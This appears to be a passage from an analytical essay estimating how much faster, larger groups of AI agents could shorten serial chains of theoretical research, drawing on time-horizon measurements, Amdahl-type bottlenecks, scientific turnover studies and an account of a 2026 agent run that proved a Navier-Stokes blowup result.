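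Without this arrangement, even a translation can have a serial step. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 agent runs to translate a 500-page combinatorics textbook in a week, for about $100,000. The agents had to add their work to one shared copy through a single queue. By the time an agent reached the front, others had often changed the copy, so the agent had to revise its work to fit.

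Six agents on Prove2Me later translated another textbook in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines compared with the earlier project's 130,000. They took less than twice as long with a tiny fraction of the agents. The books were different and the models newer, so we can't tell how much the platform helped, but a project of this size clearly doesn't need 30,000 runs.

### Filling in a map and finding one

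In the prime-gaps project, the classification and both of the large translations, the leading idea existed before most of the workers joined. This fits Soares's view that people can divide work once they have the right concepts. It's weaker evidence than it seems, because people rarely recruit a hundred workers, or pay for billions of tokens, without some idea of what they should do. We would see the same pattern if large teams without a leading idea did reasonably well but were rare. The stalled Polymath projects suggest that such teams do badly, though those projects also ran short of people willing to continue.

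There are exceptions. The first Polymath group changed its plan and succeeded anyway, and group theorists kept finding new exceptional groups while proving that the list was complete. In both cases they could tell quickly when they had found something. The Polymath participants could check a proof, and Janko could show that the group he had found was simple and wasn't on the list. A new account of what "if I took the other bill" means would be harder to recognise, so many people proposing such accounts would get less out of one another's work.

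The classification of finite simple groups gives a rough idea of how much time agents could save. Brauer proposed the strategy in 1954, Gorenstein set out the full programme in 1972, and the last gap was closed in 2004. If agents could have done everything after 1972 instantly, the project would still have taken 18 years instead of 50, a speed-up of less than three. Assuming instant work is optimistic, since the agents spent their 24 days translating proofs that already existed. But the calculation also assumes that agents would have saved no time before 1972, when much of the work was one or two people thinking hard about a long argument. An agent that thinks faster could shorten that work too.

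## How much time faster researchers save

A researcher who thinks faster can shorten even the steps that can't be divided among people. If an automated researcher goes through the same line of thought *s* times as fast as a person, a chain of steps that would take people *L* years takes it *L*/*s* years. At *s* = 50, one of Soares's 25-year pieces would take six months. This holds even if Soares is right that the steps must come in order and that a thousand newcomers wouldn't help.

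### Faster minds and larger groups

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called a human mind that was merely sped up "weak superhumanity". He doubted that speed could make up for lack of ability, and suggested that a dog's mind running very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a mind that does what a human mind can do but much faster, a large group of minds that together outperform any existing group, and a mind whose thinking is of higher quality. He expected the large group to do best on problems that its members could divide among themselves. The fast mind wouldn't need to divide the work, and Bostrom estimated that at 10,000 times human speed it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

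The formula *L*/*s* assumes that the researcher would eventually reach the result at human speed. Vinge's dog never would, so its *L* is infinite and dividing by 50 doesn't help. Speed does help a researcher who goes wrong and can recover. Einstein lost almost three years to his wrong turn, on Straumann's account, and escaped it by calculation and argument. At 50 times his speed, the same detour would have taken about three weeks.

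### Speed multipliers in forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, gives separate figures for how many AI copies run and how fast they work. In March 2027, its fictional leading company runs 200,000 copies of a model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. By September it has 300,000 copies that think about 50 times as fast as people, so each does about a year of thinking every week.

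The 30 comes partly from how the forecasters define a "superhuman coder", which is a system that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. They say it might do this without thinking 30 times as fast. In the scenario, the March workforce makes AI research only about four times as fast overall, because research also needs good judgement and computing power for experiments.

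Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) offers a way to think about such numbers by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. The first has a week to do its research, the second a year and the third 50 years, and each also has more researchers than the one before. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects the first company to achieve far less than the second, as most people would, should also expect the third to achieve far more. They chose the factor of 50 for illustration. Chan and colleagues similarly say AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times slower. But losing most of their time could hurt today's companies more than extra time would help, because they have chosen their methods to suit the time they have.

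The AI Futures Model, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and others built after *AI 2027*, uses a multiplier for the overall pace of AI progress. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4 per cent. They stress that 1.7 times the progress is a much bigger change than making every employee 1.7 times as productive.

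So 1.7 isn't an estimate of *s*. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that its agents do three days' work for every day of work its human researchers do. That isn't an estimate of *s* either, because it could come from three agents working at human speed or one agent working three times as fast.

### Why a model has to write in order to think

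A language model produces text one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, often around a hundred. Each layer processes all the text at once, but needs the output of the layer below. A single pass therefore contains only about a hundred sequential steps, however large the model is. To take more steps, the model has to write a token, add it to the text and start another pass.

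In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Yuxi Liu, Konpat Preechakul and colleagues argue that this matters for many real problems, such as predicting how colliding objects will move. They call a problem inherently serial if no network can solve it in a small number of layers, even with a huge number of processors in each. Letting a model take more steps in sequence helps with such a problem, but adding parallel computation doesn't. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had already proved that a model that writes enough intermediate text can, in principle, solve every problem in P, the class of problems that one processor can solve reasonably fast. If the usual conjectures in computer science are right, a model that has to answer in a single pass can't solve all of them.

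This supports the distinction between faster researchers and more researchers. Making a model write faster would let it finish the trillion squarings of a time-lock puzzle sooner, while running a thousand copies of it would not. We can't infer from this how many steps an insight needs, because these results, like P-completeness, concern exactly specified problems.

### Estimating the thinking speed of a 2026 model

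A model takes its steps by writing, so we can start estimating *s* from its output speed. Leading models in 2026 wrote roughly 50 to 100 tokens a second at ordinary prices.

The amount of text in a human line of thought is much harder to estimate. People speak about 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2024) estimates that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits a second, whether typing or playing a video game. English carries roughly one bit per letter and a token is about four letters long, so this comes to two or three tokens a second. But silent thought can be faster than speech, and a mathematician can also spend ten minutes on a problem without thinking of anything worth writing down.

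A model may also need more text than a person to make the same progress, because it writes out dead ends that an expert would dismiss immediately. Nobody has measured this for theoretical research, so the figures in the table are guesses. Working hours are easier to estimate. A model can work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as many as a person working 40 hours, though someone who also thinks about the problem outside work might put in 84.

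| | Slow case | Middle case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model writes per second | 50 | 70 | 100 |
| Tokens a person thinks per second | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Tokens the model needs for each of the person's | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Hours the model works for each of the person's | 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Thinking speed, *s* | 1 | 33 | 420 |
| Time for a 25-year chain | 25 years | 9 months | 3 weeks |

In the middle case, the model writes 70/3 = 23 times as fast as the person thinks. It needs three times as much text, so it is only about eight times as fast, but working longer hours raises this to 33. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If they are independent, a reasonable range for *s* is about 5 to 160, and the 25-year chain takes between two months and five years. It would be better to time people and a model on the same theoretical problem, which would avoid counting tokens.

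A developer can also pay for more speed. Chips spend much of their time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so providers serve many users with each fetch. If they serve fewer at once, each user gets text faster but pays a larger share of the cost. In February 2026 Anthropic began selling a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that wrote up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the price per token. At that speed, the middle estimate of *s* would rise to about 80, but an hour of a fast copy's work would cost 15 times as much as an hour of an ordinary copy's work.

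At the normal price of $25 per million tokens of output, a copy that writes 70 tokens a second all year costs about $55,000, and a fast copy costs about $830,000. (Rereading earlier text would cost extra.) *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would cover the output of about ten fast copies or 150 ordinary ones. So a company could afford to run a few fast copies on one urgent theory, but a million of them would cost about $830 billion a year for output alone.

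Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that better software halves the computation needed to run a model of a given ability about every six months. Developers can use the savings to run more copies and, to some extent, to run each copy faster.

### How long a task models can finish

The formula also assumes that the model keeps making progress to the end of the chain. A system that gets stuck after two hours gains nothing from running for the equivalent of 25 years. Forethought noted that in 2025, AI systems could beat human experts at some research tasks when both had two hours, but people did better as they got more time.

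METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI models can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

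If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028 and 25 working years in early 2030. The length of the horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27 hours between 12 and 62. The scarcity of long tasks adds to the uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) discussed a model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

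An error of this size would move the forecast dates by only about four months. Whether each doubling is equally hard matters more. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the systems than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how hard the step from a week to ten weeks will be.

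Horizons are also much shorter on companies' actual work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, complete 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two or three hours, a tenth of METR's figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80 per cent success. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours, but he puts the figure at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon is growing much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. He discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

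The time horizon doesn't measure how long a model runs. A model might finish a 27-hour task in one hour or in forty, so the horizon can't replace the estimate of *s*. It doesn't measure insight either, because most of the tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. METR has also begun testing judgement, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability. Its staff found none of the designs useful, but they rated the newest models just above the required standard for this kind of task, which models had clearly missed a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is closer to the daily work of agent foundations than repairing software is.

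### Mistakes in a long chain

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that AI agents' results fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. On this model, an agent that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a human 27 hours would succeed at a quarter of 54-hour tasks and about one in a thousand 270-hour tasks.

The agent needs far fewer attempts if its work can be checked along the way. Suppose someone can divide the 270-hour task into ten pieces and test each one as soon as the agent finishes it. The agent repeats each piece until it succeeds, which takes two attempts on average, so it completes the task after about 20 short attempts. If nobody can check the work until the end, the agent needs about a thousand full-length attempts.

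Agents could translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem partly because Lean checked every lemma as they went. There is no such test for a new definition, and its faults may stay hidden for a long time. An agent building on a bad definition would go wrong as Einstein did with his 1913 theory, and thinking faster would only help it build more on the mistake before something exposed it. But agents can sometimes catch their own errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

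### Remembering what came before

The leading models of 2026 can take in about a million tokens at once. A model writing 70 tokens a second reaches that limit in about four hours. It then has to continue from a summary, or keep notes in files and look things up. In the middle case above, those four hours correspond to about 31 hours of human thought, so a model working through a 25-year chain would have to condense its work about 1,600 times.

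Each summary can lose something. A shared graph of statements kept the agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem from losing track, but those statements were exact, and a computer had checked the proofs. A vague feeling that a definition is wrong would be harder to record in a useful way.

People also change as they work. A mathematician who has spent a year on a problem can often sense that an approach won't work before being able to say why. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it can rely only on its notes. Developers could train it on what it has written, but Chan and colleagues say full training runs can take three months or more. They suggest repeatedly training the same model further instead, though it is unclear how much this can improve it. If a fast researcher had to stop for even a month of training after every human-equivalent year of thought, a 25-year chain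 would take at least two years.

### One research process that is already faster

METR's assessment of Anthropic measures a whole research process, including the parts that AI doesn't speed up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined its internal data. They found that the models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use.

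The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could interpret the data as a single jump in ability instead of a lasting change in pace, but he thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and the models are close to the top score on more and more of them. Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't separate the effect of faster thinking from the effect of more or better copies.

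Suppose AI makes one part of the research 33 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. By Amdahl's law, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means that the unchanged part used to take about 58 per cent of the time. Even infinitely fast AI would then raise the overall speed-up only to about 1.74, so Anthropic would gain far more by giving AI more of the work than by making it faster. Anthropic is already handing over more work. Chan and colleagues cite its report that the share of research and development work its AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

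The part that stays slow includes experiments, other waits, and decisions that people keep for themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A theory that needs no experiments would avoid some of these delays. But if people's judgements took up even a tenth of a 25-year chain and stayed at human speed, the chain would take at least two and a half years, however fast the AI was.

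## Delays that faster thinking does not remove

Most research involves waiting as well as thinking. Suppose the longest chain of steps that must be done in order contains *L* years of thought at human speed and *B* years of waiting. A researcher who thinks *s* times as fast then needs *L*/*s* + *B* years. At 33 times human speed, 25 years of thought take about nine months, so one year of waiting would more than double the total.

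Researchers can do other work while they wait, and a wait outside the longest chain of dependent steps doesn't delay the final result. But a fast researcher soon runs out of other work. At 33 times human speed, a three-month wait leaves time for about eight years' worth of thought, all of which has to go into problems that don't need the missing result.

### Experiments and training runs

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones treats research as a set of tasks. People do some of them, and machines such as microscopes, particle accelerators and AI do the rest. How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the slow tasks limit the benefit of the fast ones. In his main example, the total time is the sum of the times for each task, as in Amdahl's law.

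A third of the research budget in this example goes to machines. If the machines became infinitely good at their present tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. In the model, those tasks also take up a third of the time at the start, so completing them instantly makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then spend the machines' budget on the remaining tasks, which makes those 1.5 times as fast too, for a total speedup of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

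The second gain depends on money being able to speed up the remaining tasks. It can't if they are experiments of fixed length, or steps that one person has to think through in order. The table shows how the limit changes when AI also takes over some of people's tasks and is infinitely good at everything it does. The last column shows the limit if money can't speed up the remaining tasks.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Jones's limit on the speed-up | Limit if extra money doesn't help |
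|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25 per cent | 4 | 2 |
| 50 per cent | 9 | 3 |
| 90 per cent | 225 | 15 |

To make research ten times as fast, AI has to take over just over half of people's tasks in Jones's version, and 85 per cent of them if money doesn't help.

Jones has some evidence that slow tasks hold research back this strongly. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and their estimate for the typical field was close to the value in the example. But they compared teams of different people, so they measured how much a weaker colleague holds back a stronger one. A slow experiment might hold back a fast thinker more or less than that. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a formula with weaker bottlenecks, in which unlimited AI researchers with fixed computing power make AI software progress about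 30 times as fast.

The limit on speedup may be much higher for theory. Jones thinks superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics enormously, because nearly all of its tasks are thinking, but might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly. If Altair is right that agent foundations already has the facts it needs, most of that field's work is thinking too.

Alignment theory as a whole probably needs more experiments, because it has to apply to the AI systems people actually build. A theorem about an idealized agent can be correct without applying to a trained neural network. Researchers have to test networks to find out whether it applies, and because nobody can measure alignment directly, they may need several different tests to answer one question.

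These tests can be quick if small models are good enough. The five agents that worked on a known flaw in a model stopped after at most 48 hours. If a test requires training a leading model from scratch, it can take three months or more. And if a theory is about systems far more capable than today's, some of its tests can't start until someone has built such a system, though it would be better to find any errors in the theory before then.

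Sometimes a finished theory has to wait for an experimental test. In 1915 Einstein could immediately check his field equations against the drift in Mercury's orbit. He had also predicted how much the sun's gravity would bend starlight, but astronomers could measure that only during a total eclipse, and they didn't get convincing results until the eclipse of May 1919. Faster thinking would have given Einstein the equations sooner, but it would not have changed the date of the eclipse.

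### How short a cycle can get

Many of these delays recur, because researchers run an experiment, use the result to improve their ideas and then run another. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) studies the same pattern in AI systems that help to build better AI systems. He calls the length of one cycle the "generation time". It can be seconds when an AI system rewrites the software around a model, months when developers improve the main training run, and decades when engineers replace the technology for making chips. AI could shorten all of these, but Ord expects each to reach a minimum.

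He illustrates why the minimum matters with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers run on those computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years they would have completed infinitely many doublings. But if no doubling can take less than three months, they would complete only five in those four years, and four a year after that. Computers would still become 16 times as fast every year, but each doubling would take as long as the one before it.

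Ord proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time (the length of each cycle) falls towards zero, however large the improvement in each cycle. He doesn't think anyone expects truly infinite growth, but a minimum cycle time also limits how quickly a theory can be developed. If a theory needs ten rounds of experiments and each takes at least three months, it needs at least two and a half years, even if the thinking between rounds takes no time. Running many experiments at once may reduce the number of rounds, but only by testing ideas that somebody has already had.

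Very short cycles are a poor substitute for long ones. An AI system could redesign its own software every few seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. A theorist who keeps thinking without new experiments may have a similar problem, unless the field already has all the facts it needs.

### Raising new researchers

Part of Soares's case for long chains is that a field built around a half-right framework may have to wait for people who learned that framework as students. They know it well enough to understand the remaining confusion and are young enough to find a different way of looking at it. Soares believes this happened in analysis, mathematical logic and quantum physics, and that alignment may need three such rounds.

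If a student starts learning the framework at 20 and replaces it at 30, three rounds take 30 years. One of Soares's readers thought even a single round could take that long, arguing that younger researchers need 20 or 30 years to develop serious criticisms of a field's founders. The reader couldn't think of anyone who had sped this up.

Soares quotes Max Planck's claim, now known as Planck's principle, that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Researchers who tested whether established scientists are slower than younger ones to accept a revolutionary theory found little evidence that they are. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) instead studied what happens to ordinary research in a life-science field when one of its leaders dies.

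Azoulay and colleagues found 452 eminent scientists who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used a program that compares the wording and subject labels of papers to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently worked. They then compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths, so a difference afterwards was probably due to the death.

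After a scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Everyone else published 8.6 per cent more, which had offset the decline five years after the death. The increase among non-collaborators was largest for papers that ended up in the most-cited 1 per cent, which rose by about 38 per cent, while the least-cited papers became slightly less common.

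The results support Planck's principle in a weak form. The dead scientists hadn't usually blocked anyone directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that decide on government grants and only three had been journal editors. Other researchers seem to have stayed out of the subfield because they didn't want to challenge a leader. When they entered, they brought newer ideas and cited different work, but they rarely overturned what the subfield already believed.

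Most of them were experienced scientists from other subfields, not a new generation. That is a problem for Soares's version of the argument, in which the field has to wait for students to grow up. If people who could improve a field already work in neighboring fields, the wait could end as soon as they feel free to move. The study can't settle this, because it includes hardly any changes as large as the ones Soares has in mind. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying it to other kinds of science. People in agent foundations work alone or in very small groups, and Azoulay and colleagues suggest that such fields may change more smoothly.

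Where a field does need new people, training them is taking longer. Benjamin Jones collected the birth dates of about 56,000 American inventors for *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008). Among those whose first recorded patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that patent rose by about eight months per decade. His earlier paper *Age and Great Invention* (2005) reports that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors were about six years older at the time of their achievement by the end of the twentieth century than at its start. Jones's explanation is that everyone has to learn from the beginning, and each generation has more to learn.

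### Whether new models can replace new generations

AI developers avoid most of this delay. They can train a new model in months, then copy it, with everything it has learned, in minutes. Three successive three-month training runs take nine months, compared with 30 years for three successive rounds of students. Even a new session with an existing model, which starts with no memory of earlier work, has some of a newcomer's advantages. It has no career or relationships with famous colleagues to protect, and fear of challenging a leader seems to be much of what kept outsiders away in the life sciences.

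A model can also combine expert knowledge of a field with ideas from outside it. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones said that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less influential their next paper tends to be. The drop was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s. The newcomers who did so well after a leading scientist's death may have been exceptions who moved because they already had a good idea. Models learn from text in nearly every field, so they may be able to bring in ideas from elsewhere without the same loss of influence.

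But a fresh session isn't a new generation in Soares's sense, because it is only a copy of the same model. A newly trained model differs more, but it still learns from the existing literature, which contains the field's mistakes as well as its results. Hilbert picked up one of Einstein's mistakes in much this way. If developers also train the new model on what its predecessors wrote about the problem, it may be even more likely to keep the old framework.

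Soares's students learn the half-right framework too, of course. He hopes that some of them will understand it thoroughly and still be willing to drop it. Developers could try to produce this willingness by training models on criticism of the framework, or by leaving out part of the literature. They could test the idea on history, by training a model only on text from before 1912 and seeing whether it gets any closer to general relativity. (Far less text survives from that period, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little to learn from.)

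Developers would also need a way to reward models for finding better theoretical frameworks. Ord points out that much recent progress in AI has come from training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Developers can easily reward a model for proving a theorem within the old framework, but to reward it for finding a better one, somebody would have to recognise that framework as better, and anyone who could do that reliably would already have solved much of the problem.

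The months it takes to train a new model are a reasonable minimum for replacing a generation of researchers, but only if the new model approaches the problem differently. If it doesn't, developers can train three models in nine months and still have the equivalent of one generation. But a new generation may not be necessary, because researchers sometimes replace their own theories, as Einstein did with his 1913 theory of gravity.

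### Getting people to accept a theory

A finished theory of alignment has no effect until the people who build AI systems use it, and they will want reason to believe it first. Checking new work takes a long time in normal science. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that finding scientists willing to review a paper now takes months, and that revisions can take years. Developers in a hurry could skip the journals, but someone would still have to read the theory. If an expert can carefully read five pages of difficult new theory a day, a 500-page theory takes 100 working days, or about five months. Ten experts could check 50 pages each in two weeks, though at least one person would still have to understand how the parts fit together.

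People may also need a second argument before they accept the first. Church's definition of computability did not persuade Gödel, but Turing's analysis of mechanical procedure did. The analysis added little to what anyone could calculate, but it gave people a reason to think the definition was the right one. Automated researchers could shorten some of this wait by producing such arguments quickly, writing shorter explanations and answering questions at any hour.

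Computers can take over part of the checking. Jones notes that AI systems able to verify their own work would reduce the need for human verification. That solution is harder to accept here than in other fields, because people need the theory to judge whether they can trust such systems. Even if Lean checks every proof, people still have to decide whether the definitions and assumptions fit a real model.

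If people have to approve only the final theory, there is a single wait at the end. The total delay is much longer if they also have to approve each change of direction. If each decision takes a month, ten decisions add ten months, which is longer than the nine months a researcher at 33 times human speed would need for 25 years of thought. Developers can shorten the wait by letting the automated researchers choose their own direction, but they would then discover a bad choice later.

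Some of these decisions also involve people outside the company. Ord warns that AI that speeds up AI research could outpace both the company's own deliberations and society's ability to understand what is happening. The possible responses he lists include limiting how much AI capabilities may increase each month and requiring pauses when they reach certain levels. These measures would give people more calendar time to read and decide, without making them faster at either.

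## What the AI proofs of 2026 show about time and numbers

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. For some of these problems, the developers published how many agents ran, how long they ran, or how much they wrote. Pure mathematics is a good check on the estimates of thinking speed and group size, because hardly any of it has to wait for experiments. If agents finish a proof in a week, the longest chain of steps they still had to do one after another took them at most a week.

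### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. Its speed might instead become infinite within a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

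The official problem comes in four versions, and a solution to any of them counts. Versions A and B ask for a proof that a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth. Versions C and D ask for a fluid that blows up, and here an outside force may push the fluid as long as the force itself is smooth. (Each pair covers infinite space and a space that repeats itself.)

OpenAI announced a proof of C and D on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, getting longer, thinner and faster until the speed becomes infinite, while the total energy stays finite. Any motion satisfies the equations if we can choose the force freely, so the difficulty is keeping the force smooth. In the solution, terms such as acceleration and viscosity grow without limit near the singularity but cancel so precisely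 that only a smooth force remains.

According to OpenAI, the work began on 1 September. The company had been training a new model for four days when its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the Millennium problems that were still open and a few others. The groups received different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove A or B while others tried C or D. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

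OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that a singularity can form without an outside force. After seeing that proof, the staff decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler proof to start from.

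They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received the collected insights finished the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes had taken 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

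### What fits into 88 hours

If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about 100 years, in less than four days. Each wrote 13 million tokens on average, or 41 a second. That is slightly below the usual speed of leading models, so the agents could have been writing most of the time.

The estimate of 100 agent-years is probably too high, because the 88 hours run from the first launch and may include the Euler stage. If the Euler agents started on the first day, about 38 hours remained after they finished. Ten thousand agents would then have supplied 43 agent-years and each written 95 tokens a second, which is within the normal range.

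The longest chain doesn't depend on which of these is right. Its steps may have passed through hundreds of agents, but they all had to happen within 88 hours. At the middle estimate of thinking speed, 33 times that of a person, 88 hours is equivalent to about four months of human research. The wider range of 5 to 160 times gives 18 days to 19 months. To fit one of Soares's 25-year pieces into the run, the agents would have had to think about 2,500 times as fast as a person, roughly 16 times the top of that range.

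So the agents had only a short chain of steps left, given the papers they could read and the model they ran on, and they could put an enormous amount of labour into it. We don't know how much of that labour was useful. *The Positive Defect Problem* points out that OpenAI's papers describe no method, so outsiders can't trace which agents' results the final proof relied on.

Such a large group could function because few pairs of agents communicated. Each agent sent about 270 messages, or one every 20 minutes. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one recipient, at most about one pair in 19 ever exchanged a message. Brooks's argument against large teams assumes that everyone has to keep up with everyone else, which almost no agent did here. However, agents who seldom communicate can easily duplicate each other's work.

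OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote on all the problems would have cost a customer $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. OpenAI itself would have paid less. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) cite an outside guess of about $1 million in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

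### What the agents started with

Mathematicians had spent years bringing this proof within reach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* begins the story in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo showed that the Euler equations can blow up in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. That singularity depended on the cylinder's walls, which are absent from the Millennium problem. Hou and Luo had relied on computer simulations, and most researchers in the area went on to do the same.

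In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that didn't use simulations. He and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, built solutions from an infinite sequence of layers that together produce a singularity, though no single layer has one. By 2023 they had made a version of the Euler equations blow up in this way. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one. The remaining problem was to find a sequence of layers whose total force stayed smooth.

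Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked privately on that step for about a year, using Claude and Codex. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), a paper from Buckmaster's group about flow through porous materials, describes part of the process. The mathematicians used Claude to identify the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduce it, then simplified it with many ideas of their own. Progress was slow until mid-August, when the pair obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations. They checked it in Lean within a week and released it the night before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says that OpenAI's run began after word of the pair's progress reached the company. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before the pair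 released it.

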